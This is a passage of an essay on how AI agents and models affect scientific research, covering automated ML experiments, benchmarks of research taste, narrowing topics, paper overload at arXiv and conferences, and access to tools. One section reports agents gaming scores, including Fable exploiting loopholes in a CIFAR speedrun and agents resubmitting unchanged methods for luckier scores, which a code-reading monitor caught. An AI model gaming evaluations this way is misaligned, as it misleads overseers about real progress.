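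Chen and colleagues also compared 30 runs that started from the researchers' ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and found no clear difference. If the researchers had known something important that the agents did not, their ideas should have helped the agents. But the agents could abandon the human idea after a fair try, and both groups had read the same literature. With that many attempts, the starting point may not matter much.

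### What a cheap score makes possible

The main difference between these successes and failures is how easily an agent can find out whether an idea is good. Chen and colleagues' agents got a fairly reliable answer after half an hour, so they had time to be wrong a hundred times. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to judge whether a weak result meant that the hypothesis was false or that the experiment was too small, and they usually judged wrongly.

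This would also explain why AI has done so well in mathematics, where a computer can check a formal proof, and why METR limited its estimate of faster progress at Anthropic to well-specified tasks. Zhang (2026) makes a related argument about social science in *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming*. He expects agents to do well at work that people can write down as rules and badly at work that depends on unwritten knowledge of a field. In his view, both kinds occur at every stage of a project, so researchers can't simply choose the question themselves and delegate the rest. He did not test this argument.

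An easily measured score is not enough, though, since Epoch AI's agents could measure their progress and still failed. This may be partly because they had to beat a strong existing method, whereas Chen and colleagues' agents started from small models with obvious faults that nobody had yet tried to fix. Testing a new post-training method also presumably takes much longer than half an hour, so 3,000 GPU-hours may not have allowed many serious attempts.

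Agents can also raise a score without having a better idea. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Fable set the best result at training a small image-recognition model to 94% accuracy as fast as possible, but also exploited loopholes in the rules. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of their agents' 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score, as Epoch AI's agents had done. An automated monitor that read the agents' code and reasoning kept all 39 out of the reported results.

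### Judging proposals without testing them

If a model could predict which ideas were worth testing, it would depend much less on having a score that is easy to obtain. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can do this for AI safety research. Experienced researchers compared pairs of proposals, discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores. The test kept only the 92 pairs on which the researchers felt strongly, and models had to pick the preferred proposal in each. Claude Fable 5 was right 60% of the time. *TASTE* estimates that an experienced researcher would be right 77% of the time.

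Someone guessing at random on 92 pairs would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time. Fable 5's score is therefore only just distinguishable from guessing, though clearly below the human estimate.

The researchers and Fable 5 may both have fallen short of their best. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and said that Fable 5 had written little before answering and could not search the web.

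A more basic limitation is that TASTE measures agreement with experts who had not seen the ideas tested. Si and colleagues' follow-up showed that experts can rate an idea very differently once someone has carried it out, so a model that disagreed with the experts on 40% of pairs might be right about some of those pairs. To find out, someone would have to carry out both proposals in each pair, which would take more than 18,000 hours at 100 hours per project.

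*SoundnessBench* (2026) tests the narrower question of whether models can recognise unsound machine-learning proposals. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024, approved almost everything, so it recognised every proposal that experts had judged sound but only 5% of those they had judged unsound. With a harsher prompt, it recognised 56% of the unsound proposals but only 74% of the sound ones. The model could distinguish them to some extent, but its verdicts depended heavily on how strict the prompt was. A scientist who asks an assistant like this to assess her idea will probably be told that it is sound.

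### Fewer topics across a field

AI could improve each scientist's ideas and still leave a field with a poorer collection of them, if everyone works on the same things. The largest study of this, by Hao, Xu, Li and Evans (*Nature*, 2026), found that scientists who use AI publish 3.02 times as many papers and receive 4.84 times as many citations. But across science as a whole, Castellacci and colleagues report, the study found that AI use was associated with a 4.63% narrower range of topics and 22% less engagement between scientists.

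Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics by placing papers on a kind of map, with papers about similar subjects close together, and comparing how much of the map was covered by papers that used AI and papers that didn't. They measured engagement by how often papers that build on the same earlier work also cite each other. Lower engagement means many people are responding to the same popular paper without responding to one another.

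The study covers 1980 to 2025, and for most of that time "AI" did not mean an assistant. Hao and colleagues divide the period into traditional machine learning up to 2014, deep learning (large neural networks) from 2015 to 2022, and generative AI from 2023. An astronomer who trained a neural network to classify galaxies in 2017 counts as an AI user, but one who got her research question from a chatbot would probably not count unless she mentioned it in her paper.

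The range of topics probably narrowed because AI-based work moves to subjects with plenty of data. A neural network needs thousands of labelled examples, so researchers are drawn to questions where those examples already exist. A language model, however, can help a historian of science who has only a dozen letters to work from. Assistants could therefore narrow the range of topics by less than 4.63%, or even widen it. It is also hard to tell how much of the narrowing AI caused, since scientists in data-rich subjects already had the most reason to use it.

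Assistants could also narrow research by giving everyone the same suggestions. In 2024, Si and colleagues had their model generate 4,000 ideas on a topic, and all but about 200 were near-duplicates of others. Chen and colleagues' agents still converged in 2026. Of their methods for sycophancy, 98% used one basic approach, and 95% of those for power-seeking used another. In both cases the agents followed the dominant literature. Using a different company's model may not help much. Castellacci and colleagues cite a study in which leading models from four providers made strongly correlated errors (above 0.8) in chemistry and physics.

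In *IdeaTaste*, the models' proposals as a group could draw on as wide a range of earlier papers as a human research community does. This is some evidence against the worry that assistants will push everyone towards a few famous papers, but people can read different papers and still end up with the same plan.

### Whether cheap attempts lead to riskier ideas

People who are more hopeful about AI can reply that scientists choose safe topics because failed projects take up so much time, and that AI greatly reduces that time. Suppose a risky idea has a 5% chance of working and takes 60 days to test. A doctoral student with 900 working days could test 15 such ideas and would have a 54% chance of at least one success, which is a big risk to take with her degree. If AI cut each test to 12 days, she could test 75 ideas and would almost certainly succeed at least once.

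The best example comes from mathematics. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes how Claude reached the partial result on the zeta function that Anthropic reported in August 2026. An Anthropic employee with no mathematical training had asked it to make a serious attempt at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude started from more than 600 ideas and used about 60 additional agents to work on them. No mathematician would have spent years following up 600 ideas when nearly all of them would fail, but one line of work raised the share of zeros proven to lie on the critical line from about 42% to more than 66%.

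Agents can also take more risks in machine learning when told to. Chen and colleagues ran two extra agents whose methods had to be novel enough to satisfy an AI judge. The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power-seeking, compared with 36 and 41 for human ideas. The new methods did at least as well on the benchmarks as the ordinary ones. In a separate test, another model tried to provoke bad behaviour in conversation. There, the more novel method did much better for power-seeking but worse for sycophancy.

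Without that instruction, agents don't seem to explore new approaches, even when trying them would cost little. In Chen and colleagues' main experiment, the variety of methods stayed flat or fell slightly as the number of attempts grew, because the agents mostly refined what had already worked. Kirgis and colleagues' agents stopped early, even though they had money left for bold experiments. Gusev and Bernal Neira had no ideas of their own to offer when they set agents to work on fields such as optimisation and catalysis. The agents quickly produced many results, much of which the two researchers describe as the incremental kind of advance that most scientists make. This is not surprising, since the researchers had asked only for correct and useful progress.

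There seems to be no good study of whether scientists choose riskier projects once they have AI. The figures from Hao and colleagues suggest that they didn't with earlier kinds of AI, but those tools made it easier to analyse data, not to try out ideas.

Trying more ideas also produces more false successes. If a researcher tests 100 risky ideas, two of them good, and her quick test passes both good ones and 5% of the bad ones, she will have about seven promising results, only two of them real. She then needs a slower and better test to tell them apart. In mathematics, the proof checker Lean can provide that test with almost no extra work. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major error in the part of their agents' work that they had checked, but estimated that a full review would take them months.

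## The argument that cheap papers harm research

Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents quickly produced work that the two researchers would need months to review. If many people work this way, a field will get more papers than its members can read properly. Critics think this could leave the field worse off even though each researcher who uses AI gains from it. Their argument has five premises:

1. AI has greatly cut the cost of a passable paper, meaning one that reviewers might accept.
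2. Careers reward papers, so researchers publish more when papers become cheaper.
3. Judging a paper has not become equally cheap.
4. The extra papers are worth less, on average, than the ones people would have written anyway.
5. The extra papers crowd out better work, which needs the same reviewers and readers.

Of the changes this argument describes, only the drop in the effort needed to write a paper is entirely due to AI. Well before models could write papers, universities rewarded long publication lists, conferences struggled to find reviewers, and people wrote plenty of forgettable papers. AI has since made the shortage of reviewers worse. The argument's conclusion depends most on the claim about crowding out, which has the weakest evidence.

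### The price of a passable paper

Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, and his colleagues built the AI Scientist, which writes machine-learning papers without human help. Users give it a general direction, such as finding something interesting about how AI learns. It then searches the literature, proposes hypotheses, drops those that don't look new, runs experiments, plots the results, writes the paper and reviews its own draft. It runs on ordinary models such as Claude Sonnet and GPT-4o.

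Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn't ready* reports that the team submitted three of the system's papers to an ICLR 2025 workshop, with the organisers' permission. The workshop accepted one. The system took about 15 hours to produce a passable paper, and Clune put the cost at around $140. Jodi Schneider, an information scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, says a graduate student might take a full semester to write a first accepted workshop paper.

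If only one attempt in three succeeds, an accepted paper costs about $420. The workshop was easy to get into, accepting about 70% of submissions, and three papers are too few to show how good the system is. If each paper had a 70% chance, at most one of the three would be accepted about one time in five, so the system could be as good as the workshop's typical author or a lot worse. Clune called the papers "okay but not great", and their flaws included made-up references and duplicated figures.

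Even so, $420 is very little compared with a semester of a student's time, and models have improved a lot since. It is less clear that AI has made it cheap to write a paper that would satisfy demanding experts. Kirgis and colleagues gave each of their agents $3,000 of model use, and the experts rejected both papers. Costs have therefore fallen most for low-quality papers. In explaining their submission rules for 2027, ICLR's organisers write that AI can now produce "paper-shaped objects" for people who cannot understand or verify the main claims.

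### Why researchers submit more

Papers that take little effort to write are a problem only if people want to submit them, and most researchers have good reason to, since hiring and promotion committees count papers. In their July 2025 essay *Could AI slow science?*, Narayanan and Kapoor cite the Nobel-winning physicist Peter Higgs, who said modern academia would not have given him a job because he would not have seemed productive enough.

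Paper mills are companies that produce fake manuscripts and sell them to researchers. *Paper mills and Review mills* explains that the researchers use them to meet the minimum requirements for promotion.

Scientists who use AI may increase the pressure on their colleagues. *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* notes that scientists who use AI tend to publish more and get promoted sooner, though this is only an association. If AI users get ahead, their colleagues will have to match them. ICLR's organisers say that both new and established researchers feel pressure to use AI to publish more.

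One reply is that universities can change what they reward. Narayanan and Kapoor think easily produced papers might eventually force them to. Some AI researchers already put their names to nearly 100 papers a year, and once anyone can do that, a long publication list will show very little about a researcher. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that only work that is hard to automate, such as a new theory, should count towards promotion.

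However, Narayanan and Kapoor also say that earlier attempts at reform have consistently failed. Institutions are slow to change, researchers learn to game any new measure, and hiring committees have to decide years before anyone can recognise real progress. A list of work that is hard to automate would also need frequent revision. A proof of a famous open problem in mathematics would surely have been on the list in 2025, but it would not be on it now.

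### More submissions for the same reviewers

Volunteer moderators at arXiv check that a submission is acceptable scholarly work. This is much quicker than peer review, but it has still become difficult. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, more than one for every five submissions.

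Submissions to arXiv took eight years to double the first time and two years the second. If they had kept growing at their earlier rate of about 10% a year, arXiv would have received roughly 24,700 in September 2026, or 39% fewer than it did. AI probably explains much of the difference, but the totals don't show how much. Submissions to arXiv's AI category have grown more than sixfold since 2024, and some of that growth must come from people joining a popular field.

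Conference submissions have grown even faster. The International Conference on Machine Learning, ICML (2026), received 24,661 submissions to its main track this year. Paper Copilot's *ICML statistics* gives 12,107 for 2025 and 9,653 for 2024. If each paper gets three reviews and each review takes four hours, this year's submissions needed almost 300,000 hours of reviewing, or about 150 people working full-time for a year. Most reviewers are unpaid. In *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience*, one of the people who oversee reviewers describes having to find time on weekends for a record load of 16 papers.

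A conference can't easily recruit enough reviewers to keep up with submissions, because learning to spot a badly designed experiment takes years. Su and Su write in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* that the pool of good reviewers has grown much more slowly than submissions. At ICLR 2026, about 20% of submissions had no author qualified to review. ICLR points out that any field with many more newcomers than experts will run short of reviewers, and that much of the growth in machine learning came before AI tools were any good at research.

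Reviewers judge whether a paper is correct and whether it is significant. ICLR describes correctness as mostly objective but sometimes very laborious to check, and significance as entirely subjective. Even before language models, reviewers did not fully check correctness. Narayanan and Kapoor say that peer review does not normally cover a paper's code, even when most of the science is in the code. They cite a study of 1,800 biomedical papers whose authors had pledged to share their data and code, which found that 93% never did.

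### arXiv's limit of two papers a month

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has allowed each person to submit at most two papers per calendar month. According to theHigherGeometer (2026), who summarised the terms on a social network for mathematicians, nobody may have more than three active submissions at once, a rule that dates from 2024. The monthly limit applies across all subjects and includes rejected papers, but not papers that a co-author submits.

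arXiv had already tried narrower measures, which Gault (2026) lists. In late 2025 it stopped taking most review articles and position papers in computer science. In January it began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established one, instead of accepting an academic email address. In May it announced one-year bans for authors who submit careless AI output. CERN Courier (2026) explains that a ban requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as citations to papers that don't exist or a leftover note from the model telling the author to fill in the real numbers. An author who deletes such a note before submitting a bad paper is therefore safe from the ban, but not from the monthly limit.

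Submissions to arXiv still rose in the first month of the limit. The server received a record 42,152 in October, 4% more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Average growth over the past two years was just under 3% a month. Monthly totals vary for other reasons, and October's might have been higher without the limit.

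But the limit could not have stopped many papers. It lets one person submit 24 a year, while researchers in Kusumegi and colleagues' arXiv sample averaged 2.38 in 2022, counting those their co-authors submitted. It is also easy to avoid. The astronomy and academic publishing blogger telescoper (2026) expects members of large collaborations to take turns submitting.

Avasthi (2026), who wants scientists to share more unfinished work, objects more fundamentally that the public record can now grow only as fast as volunteers can moderate it, however much research people are doing. She also asks why everyone should face the limit when Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, blames a relatively small share of authors for the low-quality papers. A laboratory that finishes three papers after two years of work has to hold one back for a month, while a paper mill can get around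 the limit by rotating its submitters. Rejections count toward the limit, so authors may also avoid submitting unusual work.

She is right that the limit takes no account of quality, but moderators' time also limited how many papers arXiv could process before October. Dietterich says the number of submissions was delaying good papers by days or weeks. Without a limit, people who submit one paper a year wait in the same queue as everyone else. The limit shifts some of that waiting to the people who submit most, which seems fairer, although it does little to reduce the total wait. arXiv calls the limit a stopgap while it improves its moderation tools, and Avasthi thinks arXiv should have built those tools instead.

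### Whether AI can do the judging

AI may be able to review papers as well as write them. Avasthi wants software to check whether a paper's statistics can be recalculated from its data and whether its methods support its claims. Authors would attach their raw data, code and version histories, which honest researchers produce anyway but paper mills would have to fake. Papers with complete records would get through review faster.

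Models seem good at finding faults, judging by the draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis and the papers by Kirgis and colleagues' agents. *AI and Research Papers* (2026), a post on a computational complexity blog, reports that many authors valued the feedback Google's AI gave them before they submitted to a leading theory conference. The post predicted in January that some conferences and journals would start to require an AI review alongside the human one this year.

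ICML has been more cautious. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) sets out two policies. One bans reviewers from using language models, and the other lets them use a model to understand a paper or polish their wording, but not to ask about the paper's strengths and weaknesses.

Some reviewers broke these rules. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because reviewers linked to them had used AI in forbidden ways. So AI already does some of the judging, whether or not conferences allow it. These reviewers presumably saved time, but the rejections don't show whether their reviews were worse than ones written without AI.

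Authors can use the same tools, which limits how well AI can separate good papers from bad ones. An author who checks a draft with a model ten times before submitting can remove the faults that the model can detect, which improves the paper if those faults were serious. But reviewers could once dismiss some papers in five minutes because of obvious mistakes, and editors took sophisticated prose as a sign of care. A weak paper without those mistakes takes longer to reject.

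*AI in scientific publishing* (2026) describes publishers putting more human effort into checking AI-generated papers, which makes publishing slower and more expensive. Human checks also sometimes fail. *Theoretical Physics Slop* discusses an article based on work by GPT-5 that passed review at *Physics Letters B*. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim took a while to see the problem with it, but then concluded it was nonsense. He expects more papers to get through because they look technically correct.

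Automatic checking works best on formal proofs in Lean. In January, *AI and Research Papers* predicted that such checking would take a while to reach computational complexity, where even stating a theorem in formal logic can be hard. Formalisation has become much faster since then.

But Lean does not check whether a theorem is new or interesting. An OpenAI model recently settled a long-standing question in group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, by proving that at least one group is not "sofic", which roughly means that simpler groups cannot approximate it in a particular way. Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that the proof stunned Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, until he read it as closely as he would a human's work. He and some colleagues found that it was less novel than it had seemed,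 because it combined ideas from existing papers.

It still answered the question, so the theorem matters no matter which papers the ideas came from. But specialists had to work out how much of the method was new. Models are good at searching the literature and may soon do much of that checking too. Deciding whether a result matters is harder to hand over to them. In the TASTE test of safety proposals, the best model of the summer agreed with experts only 60% of the time.

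### Correct papers with little point

arXiv's moderators see more "thin papers of narrow scope" and more "salami papers", in which researchers slice one study into several articles. Suppose Ines's agent repeats her experiment on 40 datasets with five sizes of model. All 200 results could be correct, and they would fit in one useful table. If she published them as 200 papers, each would need its own reviewers, and anyone who wanted to know whether removing near-duplicates helps would have to put the table back together.

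Researchers split their work into several small papers before AI, but each paper took longer to write. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues write that the conference now discourages "thinly sliced contributions". If an author submits several papers on related topics, each must cite and discuss the others as if they were earlier work. If someone abuses the review process for one paper, the conference can reject every paper by each of its authors, including a group leader who knew nothing about the abuse.

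ICLR's figures give some idea of the quality of the extra papers. Of the submissions to ICLR 2026 with no qualified reviewer among their authors, the conference rejected a quarter without full review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the programme committee. If it rejected few of the committee members' papers early, the submissions without a qualified reviewer were a bit less than 40% as likely to be accepted. This is evidence about inexperienced authors and not directly about AI, but ICLR says that many of these submissions clearly involved poor or AI-generated content, and that many were excellent.

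Submissions to ICML doubled between 2025 and 2026, but the acceptance rate barely changed, going from 26.9% to 26.6%. Reviewers and organisers probably accept a similar share of whatever they receive, although the extra papers may have been as good as the earlier ones. If they do accept a similar share regardless of quality, ICML's approval, which twice as many papers now have, is less useful to a hiring committee.

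In *No. 028* of a newsletter about AI and science, Torres (2026) summarises a warning from Eric Dolores-Cuenca of Yonsei University about a new kind of paper mill. The mill would train AI to find and solve important open problems in mathematics, then sell the solutions to researchers who would submit them under their own names. Software that looks for AI-written text would not help much, because the buyer could rewrite the paper first, and a referee would find no error.

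The theorems in these papers would be true, and some might be important. But the papers would harm hiring, because a university could appoint someone who can't explain the proof that won them the job. The mills would also have an incentive to produce pointless theorems, because a researcher who needs four papers for a promotion could buy the four cheapest correct proofs if nobody asks what they are about.

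It is also hard to tell in advance which papers are pointless. Avasthi argues that publishing a failed analysis or a small change to a method can save another laboratory months of work. This argument was less persuasive when readers had to find the paper among thousands. Now that models do much of the searching, such a paper takes up very little of readers' time until they need it, though a reviewer still has to spend hours on it if the author wants to publish it in a journal.

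### How screening changes what gets read

Suppose a field's reviewers can read 100 papers carefully each year. Researchers submit 100, of which 20 are good, so the reviewers read all 20. Then AI makes papers quicker to write, and submissions rise to 300, of which 30 are good. If the reviewers pick 100 at random, they will read only 10 of the good ones on average, half as many as before.

They could first screen the papers, by skimming them or having a model assess them, and then read 100 of those that pass. The table shows how many good papers they would read on average.

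| Share of good papers that pass | Share of other papers that pass | Papers that pass | Good papers read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no screening) | 100% | 300 | 10 |
| 80% | 60% | 186 | 13 |
| 80% | 30% | 105 | 23 |
| 90% | 20% | 81 | 27 |
| 100% (perfect screening) | 0% | 30 | 30 |

For reviewers to get back to reading 20 good papers, the screen has to be at least 2.25 times as likely to pass a good paper as one that isn't good. That doesn't require great accuracy. With a harsh prompt, the 2024 model in *SoundnessBench* approved 74% of sound proposals and 44% of unsound ones, a ratio of only 1.7. If it did equally well here, reviewers would read about 16 good papers, more than if they chose at random but fewer than before AI. A newer model might well reach 2.25 if "good" meant only "correct", but it would have more trouble judging significance.

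Authors can do some of the screening, because they know their own papers best. Suppose the 300 papers come from 100 authors with three each, the good papers are spread among the authors at random, and each author may submit only one. If all the authors submit their best paper, the reviewers read 100 papers, about 27 of them good, without any screening by a model. They miss a few good papers because some authors have two. They would miss more if a few authors wrote most of the good papers.

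arXiv's limit is too high to work like this for most people, but ICLR's rule for newcomers is closer. For 2027, an author can be on only one submission that has no qualified reviewer among its authors. No author can be on more than 20 in total, a limit that fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded the year before. ICLR admits that the newcomers' rule gives people a reason to add an experienced researcher's name to a paper that person did not work on.

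ICML collects the same kind of information without limiting anyone to one paper. It asks authors with several submissions to rank them, and flags a paper for closer attention if the reviewers' scores differ a lot from the author's ranking. This takes almost no effort and helps correct bad reviews, but it doesn't reduce the number that reviewers have to write.

The model may overstate the harm by counting no benefit from papers that reviewers don't read, since other researchers may find them on arXiv. But it also leaves out a harm, because it assumes that reviewers read 100 papers as carefully as ever. Conferences usually give every paper some kind of review, so a threefold rise in submissions is more likely to mean hastier reviews. Some good papers then get a bad review and are submitted again. ICLR mentions junior researchers with a backlog of such papers, which add to the next conference's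 load.

### Whether more papers slow progress

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that producing more papers can slow science as a whole, and that AI could make this worse. The number of papers published each year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but by the measures they cite, progress stayed constant or slowed. They call this the production-progress paradox. They compare giving scientists faster tools to adding lanes to a motorway when the hold-up is at a toll booth.

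Narayanan and Kapoor explain the hold-up partly by researchers' limited attention. Someone who reads 200 papers a year can cover a fifth of a field that publishes 1,000. If the field publishes 20,000, she can cover only 1% and will probably rely more on famous papers that everyone else cites. A new idea then has less chance of being noticed, so a careful researcher avoids risky ideas and writes more papers on familiar ones. Narayanan and Kapoor quote Chu and Evans, who found that when a field publishes more papers, its most-cited ones become more entrenched.

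The evidence that progress has slowed comes from several measures:

- Park and colleagues found that a shrinking share of papers is "disruptive", meaning that later papers cite them without also citing the work they built on.
- Collison and Nielsen asked scientists to compare discoveries that won Nobel Prizes. The scientists rated those from earlier and later decades about equally, although science had many more people and much more money by the end.
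- Clancy found that in 1970, 90% of Nobel-winning discoveries had come out in the previous 20 years. By 2015, only 50% had.
- Bloom and colleagues found that it takes ever more researchers to sustain the same improvement in computer chips, crop yields and life expectancy.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that these measures all have flaws. Citation habits have changed, and Park and colleagues' measure does not count AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, as disruptive. Nobel committees may simply be taking longer to recognise good work. Together, the studies are fairly good evidence that progress hasn't kept up with the number of papers and researchers. The evidence that total progress has slowed is much weaker, as Narayanan and Kapoor concede.

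If the number of breakthroughs each year has stayed the same while papers multiplied, the extra papers may have done no good, but this doesn't show that they crowded out breakthroughs. To establish that, someone would have to show that there would have been more breakthroughs with fewer papers.

Discoveries may also get harder because people have already made the easy ones. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this explains much, since new tools keep opening new fields with easy discoveries. But it could explain why a given field slows down, and would fit Bloom and colleagues' results. It could also account for some of what Chu and Evans found, because the fields that publish most are often old ones whose main ideas are settled.

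Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI could slow science even if the number of papers is not the problem. Researchers can waste years building on mistakes, and few scientists have the training to find bugs in software. Errors in the use of machine learning had already affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields before generative AI. AI models that predict well could also lead researchers to keep a wrong theory. Astronomers who placed the Earth at the centre of the universe predicted the planets' movements accurately by adding more and more small circles to the orbits, and better predictions alone would never have led them to the simpler theory that the planets orbit the Sun.

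Events since 2025 have weakened part of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor used AI research as a warning because its papers were multiplying while the pace of progress seemed mostly flat. Submissions to machine-learning conferences have since doubled, yet METR's assessment suggests that Anthropic is now improving its models about twice as fast as before. However, a company can test its own ideas and use what works without waiting for a reviewer, so its success is weak evidence about academic fields that depend on published papers.

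A reader of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that it discusses models like those of July 2025, while AI companies' predictions are about very different future models. Better models would make fewer mistakes and might find errors in old papers, as Narayanan and Kapoor themselves hope. But they would also write more papers, and people wouldn't have more time to read them. If models come to read the papers and build on the results themselves, limited human attention will hold back new results less, but it will limit human understanding just as much.

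Researchers could test the crowding-out claim by comparing fields where submissions have risen sharply since 2023 with similar fields where they have not. If the claim is right, papers with unfamiliar ideas should now take longer to attract citations in the crowded fields. The studies that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on mostly cover the decades before language models, so they can't show whether this has happened.

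## Whether AI opens research to more people

Some of the papers that overload reviewers come from people who could not have written them a few years ago. Reviewers may see these papers as a burden, but they could also be one of AI's main benefits. People who hope so talk about the democratisation of research, which can mean at least four things:

- more people can use the tools;
- more people can produce sound technical work;
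- more people get a fair hearing for sound work;
- more people have a say in which problems matter.

AI can give more people access to research tools while leaving fewer people in control of which questions get attention. Suppose the 50 mathematicians in a branch of combinatorics have settled, through years of talks and theses, on about 200 open questions worth pursuing. An AI company then releases a good model for free, and 5,000 students around the world start using it on these questions. In the same month, the company runs a stronger, unreleased model on the 20 questions that are easiest to grade, and announces 15 solutions. About a hundred times as many people can now work on the field's questions with a capable tool. But a few employees have decided which results the field will spend the next year discussing, and any doctoral student who was working on one of the 15 solved questions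 needs a new topic.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts for anyone to download. An internal model had generated them, according to MathHelm (2026), a new forum for discussing AI-generated papers. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) complained that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done". It added that the advisory group from which OpenAI claimed legitimacy had told AI companies not to test advanced problems on internal models.

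### What supporters hope AI will change

An anonymous American mathematician compares two doctoral students in Proofs and Prompts' *Could AI Help Mathematics Escape the Meritocracy Trap?* (2026). One joins a well-funded group in a fashionable area, where colleagues can suggest problems, explain techniques and introduce collaborators. The other works on a less fashionable problem and has few people to ask. Both may do careful work, but the second student is likely to finish with fewer papers and fewer people to recommend her, and hiring committees then treat the difference as merit.

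The mathematician hopes that AI can make up for some of those missing colleagues. A model can fill in the background a paper assumes, create examples, and answer the same elementary question repeatedly without embarrassing the person asking. It can't provide funding, a secure job or an excellent mentor's judgement, but it might help more people develop a question that interests them into something other mathematicians can judge. Kusumegi and colleagues raise a similar possibility, that models could replace some of the informal advice well-connected scientists give each other, but they did not test it.

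In Proofs and Prompts' *What AI can do for math* (2026), Alice Barbora Tumpach, a mathematician from a family of immigrants, says that careers depend first on resources, then on reputation, then on network, and last on good ideas, because the other three can make up for a lack of them. She felt relieved when OpenAI released its manuscripts, since she expects that "the number of publications won't matter anymore" and that she can take time to think again. She still lacks one resource, a professional AI account, but she used a basic model to correct the English of her essay.

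Sinclair (2026) argues in *Free Inquiry in Mathematics* that people should be free to play with a question, or ask a machine about it, without first showing talent or promising a discovery. He thinks experts can guide others but have no right to decide who may be curious. This is a good argument for letting everyone use the tools, but it doesn't oblige busy referees to read everything people produce with them.

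### Writing in a second language

The largest body of evidence concerns people who write in English as a second language. Kusumegi and colleagues estimated that authors with Asian names at institutions in Asia posted 43.0% more preprints on arXiv, 89.3% more on bioRxiv and 88.9% more on SSRN after they apparently started using AI. For authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries, the increases ranged from 23.7% on arXiv to 46.2% on SSRN. Kusumegi and colleagues expect the share of papers from countries where English is not the native language to grow.

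Language may not explain the whole gap. If AI mainly helps people who struggle with English, authors with Asian names should gain more in Asia than in the United States, Britain, Canada or Australia. That difference was statistically significant only on bioRxiv. But many scientists with Asian names in those countries also write in a second language, so this is only weak evidence against the language explanation.

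The dating rule that Renault and colleagues criticised is a more serious problem. It creates a false gain that grows with the share of papers the detector flags. The detector probably flags more papers by authors who struggle with English, because they have more reason to let AI rewrite their abstracts, and this would exaggerate their gain more than other authors'. Judging by Renault and colleagues' tests with random flags, flag rates of about 14% and 24% would be enough to produce gains of 23.7% and 43.0% even if AI helped both groups equally. In their reply, Kusumegi and colleagues re-estimated the overall gain but not the gain for each group.

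Kalay, at Macquarie University, used the origins of more than a million authors' names to guess who was a native English speaker, then compared arXiv abstracts from before and after ChatGPT's release. Both groups' vocabulary and style became more sophisticated, and non-native speakers' writing changed more on every measure. This is decent evidence that AI has reduced non-native speakers' disadvantage in writing, but not that their careers have benefited. Reviewers may also have stopped being impressed by sophisticated prose as more people became able to produce it.

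In *Large Language Models in Academia*, Kwon and Yang found that publication rates rose by about 8% after language models arrived. Native English speakers gained more than non-native speakers, so the gap between them widened.

Both findings could be right, because Kusumegi and colleagues estimated the gain only for people who had apparently started using AI. Suppose AI raises output by 40% for non-native speakers who use it and 20% for native speakers who do. If 20% of non-native speakers and 50% of native speakers use it, the average gain across each whole group is 8% for non-native speakers and 10% for native speakers. AI would then help non-native users more than native users but still widen the gap between the groups. In that case, the remedy would be to get the tools to more people.

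### What the best models cost

Anyone with an internet connection can use a chatbot, but heavy use of the best models is expensive. The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices. Over 220 working days, that would come to more than $500,000, which is more than any ordinary mathematics department could pay for each of its members.

Gallagher (2026), who heads the French Mathematical Society, compares AI to doping in *Slow Maths*, noting that some people have to get hold of it themselves while some institutions provide it without limit. The comparison fits the competition for jobs, where one candidate's gain is another's loss. It fits research less well, because other mathematicians can use a theorem no matter how much its author spent on AI, whereas a drug that helps one cyclist win doesn't help the other riders.

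Researchers outside a company cannot buy access to models it has not released. OpenAI's October manuscripts came from such a model, and so did Anthropic's formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem. Mathematicians outside OpenAI also could not have paid to run the search behind its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) lists open access to research tools among the questions raised by that solution.

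This disadvantage may be temporary for some kinds of work. If companies keep releasing cheaper models that match last year's best, people with small budgets will soon be able to do what only a well-funded laboratory can do today. That would help someone who wants to understand a proof or analyse a dataset. It would help less in a race to solve a famous problem, because the laboratory will have a stronger model by then.

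### What an untrained person can contribute

In a well-documented case that Anthropic reported in August 2026, an employee with no mathematical training got a new theorem from AI, a partial result on the zeta function. The employee chose the problem, which was already famous, and asked for a serious attempt. Claude and its agents found the argument, a formal proof confirmed it, and two of the company's mathematicians worked out what it meant.

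This case shows that a person can now start a piece of research mathematics without knowing the subject. But it is better evidence of Claude's abilities than of amateurs', because this person worked for a company that could run dozens of agents and had number theorists on its staff, and an amateur at home usually has neither.

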